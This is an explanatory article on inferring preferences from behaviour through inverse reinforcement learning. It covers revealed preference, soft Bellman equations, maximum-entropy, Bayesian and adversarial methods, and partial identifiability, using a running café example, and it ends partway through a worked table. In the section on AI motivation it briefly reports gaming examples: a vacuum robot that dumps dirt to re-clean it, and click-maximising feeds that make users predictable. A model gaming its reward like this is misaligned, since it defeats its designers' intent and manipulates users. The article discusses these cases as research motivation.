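# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and checking the result when the true preferences are unknown

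## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Economists and control engineers studied the problem long before computer scientists, whose name for their version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is now common. This is difficult because behaviour depends on what the agent wants, what it believes, what it is able to do and how well it chooses, and the observer sees only the behaviour.

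Take a person who stays at home every evening. She may like being at home. She may have a child to mind, or there may be no bus from her street into town. She may believe, wrongly, that the café she is fond of has shut. Or perhaps she once had a reason to stay in and now does so out of habit. The observer's record is the same in all five cases. Yet a friend who wanted to do her a good turn would leave her in peace in one case, and in the others offer to babysit, offer a lift or mention that the café is open. (If it is habit, it is not even obvious what the good turn would be.)

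### The parts of the problem

Most work on the subject describes the agent's circumstances as a Markov decision process: the agent is in some situation, acts, lands in a new situation and acts again. A *reward function* gives a number to each situation and action, standing for how much the agent wants it. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, and it may be random, as when she goes out one evening in ten. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next. Where a bus runs, walking to the stop leads to the café; where none runs, it leads to an evening at the stop. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. An agent who chooses perfectly follows the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

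$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$. If an evening at home is worth 1 to her and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then staying home every evening from now on is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$.

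Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning, which computes a good policy from rewards. It infers the reward function from a policy, or from a sample of the actions the policy produced. To do this, the observer must assume something about how a reward function turns into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption a *behavioural model*. The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes the best action, while a less strict one allows occasional mistakes. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any model an observer can write down is therefore a simplification and will be wrong in some respects.

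The five explanations for the evenings at home belong to different parts of this framework. Liking home belongs to the reward function, and the missing bus to the transition dynamics. The mistake about the café is a difference between the real transition dynamics and her beliefs about them. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which someone travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the traveller has full knowledge will infer that the trip had some other purpose, such as the walk. Habit belongs in the behavioural model, since a person acting from habit is no longer choosing what she thinks best. The child is harder to place, because one observer may hold that she wants to look after the child, which puts it in the reward function, and another that she is not free to leave, which makes it a limit on her actions. In each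 case, an observer who gets some other part wrong will tend to get the reward function wrong as well, because that is the part he adjusts to fit her behaviour.

### Predicting, copying and learning what an agent wants

People fit models to behaviour for different purposes, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Someone who wants only to predict whether a person will be at home next Tuesday evening doesn't need a reward function. They can count the evenings she has spent at home and extrapolate. Economists call such a model reduced-form, meaning that it summarises behaviour without explaining it. A predictive model may even include a false explanation and still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly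 on 99 of the 100 days.

A learner can also imitate an expert without recovering the expert's preferences. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that uses IRL to imitate an expert, and proves that its policy performs close to the expert's when judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, then a learner that encounters each feature as much as the expert does will collect the same total reward, whatever the weights are. In a well-known application described in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), researchers used recorded flights to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features, and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter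 to perform advanced manoeuvres, which did not depend on whether the learned weights matched the operator's actual preferences.

Learning what an agent wants takes more than predicting or copying its past behaviour. Suppose one person values an evening at home at 1, an evening at the café at 3 and an evening stuck at a bus stop at 0. Her neighbour values home at 3, the café at 1 and the bus stop at 0. With no bus running, neither can get further than the stop, so both stay home. Their records are identical, and observing more evenings without a bus won't distinguish them. When a bus route opens, the first person goes out and the second does not. A forecaster who extrapolated from the record is now wrong about the first person, and so is a robot that copied her. Any reward function that ranks home above the bus stop reproduces the old record. To predict what she will do once the bus runs,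 or to judge whether the bus benefited her, an observer needs a reward function that also ranks home and the café as she does.

Governments face the same difficulty whenever they consider a policy they have not tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past data contain little evidence of how Danes would behave under a low one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey by Rawat and Rust, describes how Gillingham and colleagues dealt with this. They inferred car owners' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon emissions. These are forecasts from a simulation, and they depend heavily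 on the inferred preferences, which are needed even to define "better off".

The distinction still matters at large scale. Rawat and Rust also report what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. This improvement does not show whether drivers avoid a certain road because they dislike it or because it was shut. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) likewise argue that a reward function that reproduces the routes people take now may not predict how they will respond to a toll or a closure.

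### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson started the modern discussion in 1938 with what became the theory of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson wanted to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's teaching notes) and to build it on observed demand alone. By 1947 he allowed that the two approaches could complement each other, and later economists mostly stressed their equivalence. Contrary to his original aim, most of his successors have wanted to use choices as evidence of utility rather than as a replacement for it. Economists also developed tests of whether a set of purchases is consistent with any stable preference. The method works because the economist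 knows from prices and income which baskets the shopper could have bought. We have no such list of options for the person at home, and we don't know whether the café was ever one of them.

Control engineers came to the problem through their work on machines. *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (Kalaba and Bellman, 1963) took up one form of it. A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the performance measures for which a given control rule is optimal. He asked for all of them because there may be more than one, and he solved the problem for simple linear systems with quadratic costs. Other engineers in the 1960s studied human operators, assuming that a person at the controls was optimizing something and trying to work out what it was.

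Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied the idea to real decisions made over time. The agent was Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, who decided when to replace engines. A model of perfect choice has trouble with such data because people in what looks like the same situation do different things. Extending Daniel McFadden's work on single choices, Rust assumed that the agent sees something at each decision that the observer does not. Zurcher's choices can then be optimal given what he saw, even if they look random to the observer. Rust also concluded that the data favoured a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 over one of 0, which would have meant that Zurcher ignored the future. A later recoding of the records found errors and weakened this result without reversing it.

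The machine-learning version dates from *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ng and Russell wanted to use it to acquire skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, found it to be large, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing from it. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, because any policy is optimal for an agent indifferent to all outcomes. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' models and a leading family of inverse reinforcement learning methods give the same formula for the probability of each choice, despite their separate origins.

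### Why AI researchers took it up

The reward for a game such as chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Writing one for most tasks that people care about is hard, and a machine that pursues a badly written objective competently can produce a worse outcome than one that pursues it badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot step in once a machine is running need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Its example, from a textbook, is a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media, where an algorithm designed to maximise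 clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable than by finding what they like.

Russell proposes giving a machine the sole objective of realising human preferences, instead of writing down a specific objective for it. The machine should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. If no further evidence could arrive, the machine could average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were fixed. Because evidence can arrive, the machine has a reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them correct it. Russell cites a result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to prevent that person from switching it off, and may have an incentive to allow it. Results of this kind depend on assumptions about what the robot initially believes and how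 the person chooses.

Plain IRL has two flaws. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should want her to have some, rather than want coffee itself. This is easy to fix. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of the parameter and revises these probabilities as it watches her. In one of their examples, a map has two places of high reward. An expert acting for herself goes to one and stays there, so the robot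 learns little except where the best spot is. A person who means to teach takes a path that shows both, and the robot learns much more about the whole map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is not, in general, the human's best strategy in this game, even when she knows that the robot is running an IRL algorithm.

A person who knows that a helpful observer is watching may act to inform the observer, which changes what her behaviour is evidence of. For example, she might leave home and waste an evening walking to the empty bus stop and back to show the observer her difficulty. An observer who still assumed that she was acting only for herself would wrongly conclude that she enjoys going to the bus stop.

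For years CIRL games, now usually called assistance games, could be solved only in small versions with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant must help a player build a house without being told which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses is the goal. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71 per cent of the house; with the assistant it placed or broke 158 and completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The approach now looks much more practical, but the goal was a particular arrangement of blocks, and the assistant had trained on similar houses. It also still relied on a behavioural model, in this case a model of how people build.

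*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the two players to learn good policies over repeated rounds. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which a person can reveal her goal in a single step. She does this by choosing between actions that serve the immediate task equally well but lead a robot that expects her to be informative to infer different goals.

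A more basic objection is that there may be nothing definite to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If so, a machine may be uncertain about which utility function a person has when the person has none. This objection is strong against any project that tries to reduce everything someone cares about to one number, but weaker against more modest claims. For example, a person may have no settled way of weighing friendship against solitude, but it can still be true that she would go to the café tonight if there were a bus.

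### What behaviour can reveal, and how anyone could tell

Even the modest claims raise two questions. What can an observer infer about preferences from behaviour, and under which assumptions? And how could anyone tell whether the inference is right?

Checking inferred preferences is manageable with a simulated agent, because the researcher wrote the reward function and can compare the two. With people, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody ever observes the reward function directly. Observing more evenings without a bus doesn't help, because the woman who would rather be at the café and the neighbour who would rather be at home both stay in every time. According to Tran and colleagues, journeys held back from the data can test a prediction, but testing whether a method has recovered what travellers want requires an intervention or data from a source whose preferences are already known. For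 someone who stays in, the intervention would be to run the bus. If they then go out, the observer learns something about their preferences. If they still stay in, they may like being at home, or they may not have heard that the café is open.

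## How a reward function is computed from behaviour

Suppose the bus now runs and the woman who stayed at home goes out. The town has two cafés, A and B, and over a hundred evenings she goes to A 80 times and to B 20 times. How much more does she like A?

If she always took the best option, she would go to A every night, or else she must be indifferent between the two. Most methods avoid this conclusion by assuming that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Where only tonight matters, her chance of going to A is

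$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A/\sigma}}{e^{R_A/\sigma} + e^{R_B/\sigma}}$$

The number $\sigma$ is the noise scale. When it is close to 0 she almost always picks the better café, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. Dividing $P(A)$ by $P(B)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$R_A - R_B = \sigma \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \sigma \ln 4 \approx 1.39\,\sigma$$

With a noise scale of 1, she likes A better by 1.39. With a noise scale of 0.5 the gap is 0.69, so halving the assumed noise halves the inferred preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that choices alone determine only the ratio of reward to noise, so observing more evenings would not settle the size of the gap. The ranking is the same at any noise scale, but the size of the gap can't be interpreted unless the noise is known from another source. A neighbour with the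 same 80/20 record may care twice as much about cafés and choose with twice as much noise. The record also doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards, since 101.39 and 100 fit it exactly as well as 1.39 and 0.

### The search

The two-café example can be solved with a line of algebra, but larger problems have no such formula, so the observer has to search for a reward function. Many IRL methods fit a template set out by Arora and Doshi. The observer proposes a reward function, solves for the behaviour it implies, compares that behaviour with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward function to reduce the difference, repeating these steps until little difference remains.

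In the café case, the search can start with a gap of 0 and a noise scale of 1. This predicts that she goes to A with probability 0.5, which is 0.3 too low. The search then raises the gap by a chosen multiple of the shortfall. With a multiple of four, the gap becomes 1.2. The predicted probability is now 0.77, about 0.03 too low, so the next proposal is 1.33. The next two are 1.37 and 1.38, and the proposals converge on 1.39.

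### When tonight's choice affects tomorrow

Most choices change what is possible later, and an observer who ignores this will mistake a liking for the consequences for a liking for the act. The usual tool is the *soft Bellman equation*, which works out the value of each action with its future included:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

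Here $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the situations that may follow. $V(s)$, the value of being in situation $s$, is a softened maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions available there. It is at least the value of the best action and exceeds it by at most $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The agent takes action $a$ with probability $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}$, which is the café formula with $Q$ in place of $R$.

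$Q$ and $V$ each depend on the other, so a computer starts from arbitrary values, substitutes them into the right-hand sides and repeats. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each pass shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The equation therefore has exactly one solution.

Now suppose that café A gives every customer a ticket to a concert the following evening. With a ticket she can go to the concert or stay at home, and she goes nine times out of ten. Without one she stays at home. Let the noise scale be 1 and the discount factor 0.9, and let the story end after the second evening. The nine-to-one split puts the concert $\ln 9$, or 2.20, above an evening at home. The softened maximum puts an evening with a ticket $\ln 10$, or 2.30, above an evening without one, the small extra being what the choice itself is worth. Her 80/20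 record on the first evening still says that $Q$ is higher for A by 1.39, but this now includes the discounted value of the ticket:

$$R_A - R_B = \ln 4 - 0.9 \ln 10 \approx -0.69$$

So she likes café B better, and goes to A for the tickets.

This conclusion depends on the discount factor. An observer who assumed a value below about 0.6 would conclude from the same evenings that she prefers A. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the discount factor as known, as most work in the field does, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

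### The maximum-entropy gradient

A realistic problem has too many situations for the observer to guess a separate reward for each. Instead, the observer usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which here might be minutes of walking, the fare and whether the café has music. The reward is then $R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights, and the observer searches for the weights.

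Each round of the search has two passes. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and yields a policy. A forward pass follows that policy through the transition dynamics and adds up how much of each feature the simulated person meets, discounting later amounts. With a noise scale of 1, Rawat and Rust give the direction in which to change the weights as

$$\nabla_\theta \ln L = \hat{\mu} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

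$L$ is the probability that the current weights assign to the recorded choices, $\hat{\mu}$ is the list of feature totals in the record, and the last term is the list of totals that the simulation predicts. The right-hand side is therefore the observed totals minus the predicted ones. If the real woman walks for ten minutes a week and the simulated one walks for twenty-five, the weight on walking is too high and is lowered. If the real woman hears more music than the simulated one, the weight on music is raised. The same rule produced the 0.3 in the café case.

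The search stops when the two sets of totals agree, but the simulated person may still behave differently from the real one in other respects. For example, if half the evenings are wet, a woman who walks twenty minutes on dry evenings and never in the rain has the same total walking time as one who walks ten minutes every evening. The totals would distinguish the two women if the observer counted walking in the rain as a separate feature.

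The backward pass takes the most computation, because the observer has to solve a whole planning problem to test a single guess. Six continuous quantities with ten grid points each already make a million situations. A method called guided cost learning made larger problems feasible by replacing the hand-picked features with a neural network, estimating the predicted totals from sampled behaviour (reweighted to correct for sampling from an imperfect policy), and improving the policy only a little between changes to the reward. However, a neural network has many more parameters than a short list of weights, so it needs more data.

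### How each method picks one answer

Many reward functions fit the same record of behaviour equally well, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them. Only some of these rules are closely related to what people are likely to want.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, chose the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. For each situation, their method subtracts the value of the next-best action from the value of the agent's action. It adds up these margins, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and uses linear programming to find the reward function with the highest total. This rules out the all-zero reward function, whose margin is zero. But there is no obvious reason why people should prefer what they choose by the largest possible margin. Someone who goes to A every evening may like it only slightly better than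 the alternatives. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the approach treats a demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, even though real demonstrations are noisy and the features always leave out something the person cared about.

Abbeel and Ng asked only that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights, within a size limit, that give the expert the widest margin over every policy found so far. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not the number of situations.

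On the café record (without the tickets), the algorithm might start with the policy of always going to B. It then finds weights that favour A and adds the policy of always going to A. Now it can stop, because an 80 to 20 mixture of the two policies matches her totals exactly. The mixture chooses between the policies at random only once, at the start, so the imitator goes to the same café every time. The final weights score the two cafés equally, because under any other weights one of the two fixed policies would do better than she does. This succeeds as apprenticeship, but anyone who read the final weights as her preferences would conclude that she had no preference between the cafés.

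Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate reward functions and assign a probability to each. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before any evidence, and multiplies it by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward function would have acted as recorded. Suppose the observer considers reward gaps of 0, 1.39 and 3 between the cafés equally likely, then sees eight visits to A and two to B. The three probabilities become about 11, 73 and 17 per cent. A single best guess after these ten evenings would hide a fair amount of doubt, which matters if a robot is about to act on the answer. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are expected to be zero.

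When there are many situations, there are too many candidate reward functions to list, so the method takes a long random walk among them, visiting each about in proportion to its probability. Every step requires solving the planning problem again to get $Q$ from the new reward function, perhaps thousands of times in all. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of this computation by walking among values of $Q$ instead, since computing a reward function from $Q$ takes little more than a subtraction.

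The original Bayesian method allows that the agent may slip tonight but, unlike the soft Bellman equation, values the future as if she will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. In the ticket example this changes the answer only from −0.69 to −0.59, but the difference can be larger where options branch. Suppose one street has a single café and another has two, all three equally good. If future choices are perfect, the streets are worth the same, so she takes each street half the time and the lone café gets half her visits. The soft equation, without discounting, makes the street with two cafés worth more by $\ln 2$, so each café gets a third. Rawat and Rust count this in the soft equation's favour, but the same property can produce wrong predictions. If an observer lists one of two equally good cafés twice because it has two doors, the formula predicts that she goes there two evenings in three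 instead of one in two.

*Maximum causal entropy* IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, starts from behaviour instead of rewards. Among all the policies that match the observed feature totals, it selects the most random one, because the observer should assume no more regularity than the data require. Entropy measures this randomness. An even split between two cafés has an entropy of 0.69, an 80/20 split 0.50 and a certain choice 0. Each reward weight is the multiplier on a matching constraint, and measures how strongly the policy must be shifted from pure chance to match the observed behaviour. Shifting the café policy from 50/50 to 80/20 takes a weight of $\ln 4$. The resulting policy is the Boltzmann one and satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and the weights can be found with the gradient from the last section.

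The word "causal" marks a correction to a 2008 version, which maximised the entropy of whole histories, including the part contributed by the environment. That gave extra probability to risky actions with lucky outcomes, as if the agent could control chance outcomes. The corrected version counts only the randomness in her own choices, and the two versions agree where the environment involves no chance. Neither version makes the reward function unique by itself. Uniqueness comes mostly from restricting the reward to a short list of features, which the observer chooses.

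*Adversarial* IRL, due to Fu and colleagues (2018), trains two programs against each other. A discriminator sees a single step and estimates whether it came from the person or from the learner, while the learner adjusts its policy to make the two harder to tell apart. An earlier method of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning, copied behaviour well, but the reward it produced was bound up with the transition dynamics it had trained on. Fu and colleagues therefore built the discriminator $D$ from two parts:

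$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

When the learner's policy matches the person's, the discriminator can only guess, so $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. By the soft Bellman equation with a noise scale of 1, that logarithm is $Q - V$. If each action leads to only one possible next situation, it is also $R(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. This has the same form as $f$, which suggests reading $g$ as the reward and $h$ as the value. The two $h$ terms are a case of potential shaping, which adds an amount and later subtracts it. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ is the true reward up to a constant if the environment involves no chance and the reward depends only on the situation. In their best-known test, they used the recovered reward to retrain a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs.

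In economic settings both conditions usually fail. People's rewards depend on their actions as well as their situations, so part of $g$ can move into $h$ without changing the discriminator's output. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, addressed this in a study of serial fiction readers by setting the reward for quitting a story to zero. They relied on a fact from outside the record, that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. Training two programs against each other can also be unstable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization* (2025) replaces this training with reward updates that each provably raise the probability of the demonstrations. This helps the computation settle on an answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

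### The economists' version

Rust's model of the bus superintendent leads to the same equations as a search for the most random policy, although the two look nothing alike. Kang sets out the proof step by step.

In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, each option carries a private bonus that changes from evening to evening. Perhaps tonight B has the soup she likes. She sees the bonuses, adds each to the option's $Q$ and always takes the highest total. The observer sees only her choice. Economists usually draw the bonuses from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a given option has the highest total is then given exactly by the Boltzmann formula, and the average of the highest total is exactly the softened maximum, provided the bonuses average zero. Putting these results into the ordinary equation for perfect choice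 turns it into the soft Bellman equation.

In the machine-learning version, the agent chooses a set of probabilities and receives their entropy as an addition to her reward, in place of the private bonuses. Calculus shows that the best probabilities are again the Boltzmann ones and that the best attainable total is again the softened maximum. Because the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, a given reward function produces the same policy and the same distribution of records under both accounts, so the two can't be distinguished from any quantity of such records. The proof requires the bonuses to be Gumbel, independent across options and evenings, and as widely spread as the weight on entropy implies. Rawat and Rust describe the first two requirements as restrictive and say that economists accept them largely because they make the computation manageable.

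The two accounts interpret the entropy term differently, as the café example shows. With rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B, a noise scale of 1 and no tickets, her 80/20 policy earns an average of 1.11 from the cafés themselves. Its entropy adds 0.50, for a total of 1.61. For the economist, that 0.50 is the average private bonus she collects by going to B on the nights when B suits her. In the machine-learning account, it is either a taste for variety or a mathematical device with no psychological meaning. Ramachandran and Amir treat the visits to B as errors, so in their reading the 0.50 does not exist.

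Suppose a well-meaning friend books her a table at A every evening, which is worth 1.39 a night. If her visits to B were errors, she gains 0.28 a night. If they reflected tastes that the friend could not see, she loses 0.22. The behaviour and the inferred reward function are the same in both cases, but the friend should book the table only in the first. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' reading because they find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They do mention an explanation by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing. That explanation covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

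### Estimating without a model of the environment

Most of these methods, apart from the adversarial ones, require the transition dynamics because the backward pass cannot run without them, but the dynamics are often unknown. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone would write down the probability of each possible next chapter of a serial, given the last one. Several recent estimators therefore work directly from recorded steps, each consisting of a situation, an action and the situation that followed.

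In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller observed that where choices follow the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between two values of $Q$, just as $\ln 4$ did for the cafés. The observer can therefore estimate the probabilities first and avoid solving the planning problem again for every guess at the reward function. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine this shortcut with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that corrects an estimate of value using what happened next.

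The soft Bellman equation uses the average value of the states that could follow an action, but the record contains only the state that did. An estimator that minimises the squared mismatch between the equation's two sides will therefore partly fit chance variation. GLADIUS, a method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), trains a second neural network to estimate the average and uses it to remove the contribution of chance. The reward is then $Q$ minus the discounted average.

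*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents GenPQR, a method that computes a reward function with standard tools. First, a classifier learns to predict the agent's actions. The logarithms of its probabilities form a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly. With rewards of −0.22 for café A and −1.61 for B, she would split her evenings 80/20. But these rewards only re-express her recorded choices, and in the ticket example they still rank A above B. The observer therefore adds outside knowledge, such as the reward of one reference action in every situation. Suppose that going to B and staying at home are both worth 0. A regression then works out what each action would lead to, in logarithms of probability, if the agent took the reference action ever after. After A, she would stay at home with a ticket in her hand, which she does one time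 in ten. This contributes $0.9 \times \ln 0.1$, or −2.07, and brings A's total to −2.30. B's remains −1.61. The difference is −0.69, the same as before, and the observer never had to solve for her optimal behaviour.

In simulations over 100 random seeds, GenPQR was clearly more accurate than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from occasions when the agent took the reference action. With 200 recorded histories and agents that rarely took the reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions, GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5 while DeepPQR's rose above 4. The simulations met GenPQR's assumptions that agents choose by the Boltzmann formula and that the reference action is worth zero. The results show that GenPQR uses data well when these assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for people.

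The observer does not always need the reference action. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. They also provide confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods have generally lacked. If the dynamics change, for example when a new bus route opens, the observer again needs the outside knowledge, along with a model of the new conditions, to compare policies.

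These estimators replace the model of the environment with data, but they still need the Boltzmann formula, a known discount factor and, to recover the reward itself, a correct reference reward. They also need records that cover the relevant actions, because an option that the agent almost never takes has a probability close to zero, whose logarithm is large in magnitude and poorly estimated. Rawat and Rust stress a further assumption that is easy to miss because it appears in no equation. Economists call it rational expectations, and it means that the agent's beliefs about what follows each action are correct. Suppose the woman has never noticed that her concert tickets come from café A, and thinks that a friend posts them. The records still show a ticket after every visit to A and none after a visit to B. All these estimators would treat the concerts as a reason for her visits to A, and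 would therefore imply that she likes B better by 0.69, when in fact she likes A better by 1.39.

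## Why different preferences can produce the same behaviour

The observer at the end of the last section went wrong because he did not know what the woman believed about her concert tickets. But even an observer who knows everything about an agent except what it wants can't work out its wants from its behaviour. Suppose he knows the transition dynamics, the discount factor, the agent's beliefs and exactly how it chooses, including the noise scale, and can watch it forever. Many reward functions will still fit what he sees, and some of them imply different behaviour if the agent's circumstances change. The reward function is then only *partially identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set. Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that economists and machine-learning researchers share.

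*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives about the simplest case. An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

### Changes that leave behaviour as it was

Every reward function ranks all policies by their expected discounted reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

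*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A person who chooses perfectly has no reason to act differently if all her rewards double. A Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed noise scale would choose her best option more often, so an observer who knows the noise scale can distinguish the doubled rewards from the originals.

Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action also leaves behaviour unchanged if the average stays the same, and so does changing the reward for an outcome that never happens. Suppose that a bus has a free seat half the time, and that a passenger must decide whether to board before she can see whether she will sit or stand. A reward of 4 for sitting and 0 for standing averages 2, and so does the reverse, so someone who loves to sit and someone who loves to stand will board equally often.

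*Potential shaping*, which adversarial IRL builds into its discriminator, lets the observer pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation and change the rewards to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

The agent gains $\Phi(s)$ for acting in situation $s$, but she loses the discounted value of $\Phi(s)$ when she takes the action that leads there, so the two cancel in her total discounted reward. If $\Phi$ is the same everywhere, the change raises or lowers all rewards by the same amount, which is why choices never determine their overall level.

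### Two women and a bus stop

Maria and Joan live on the same street. From home, each can stay in or go to the bus stop. At the stop, she can wait for the bus to the café or go back home. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that anyone who reaches the café stays there. In the table, the value of an action is its reward plus the discount factor, 0.9 per step, times the value of the best action at the next place.

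| Place | Action | Leads to | Maria's reward | Joan's reward | Value to Maria | Value to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay in | Home | 1 | 1 | 15.58 | 15.58 |
| Home | Go out | Bus stop | 0 | −9 | 16.20 | 16.20 |
| Bus stop | Wait | Café | 0 | 10 | 18.00 | 28.00 |
| Bus stop | Turn back | Home | 0 | 10 | 14.58 | 24.58 |
| Café | Stay | Café | 2 | 2 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

Maria likes the café and is indifferent to the journey. Joan hates going out of her front door and loves being at the bus stop, whatever she does there. Joan's reward table is Maria's after potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to 10 at the stop and 0 elsewhere. She gets a reward of −9 for going out and 10 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 9 when she goes out, so the two cancel.

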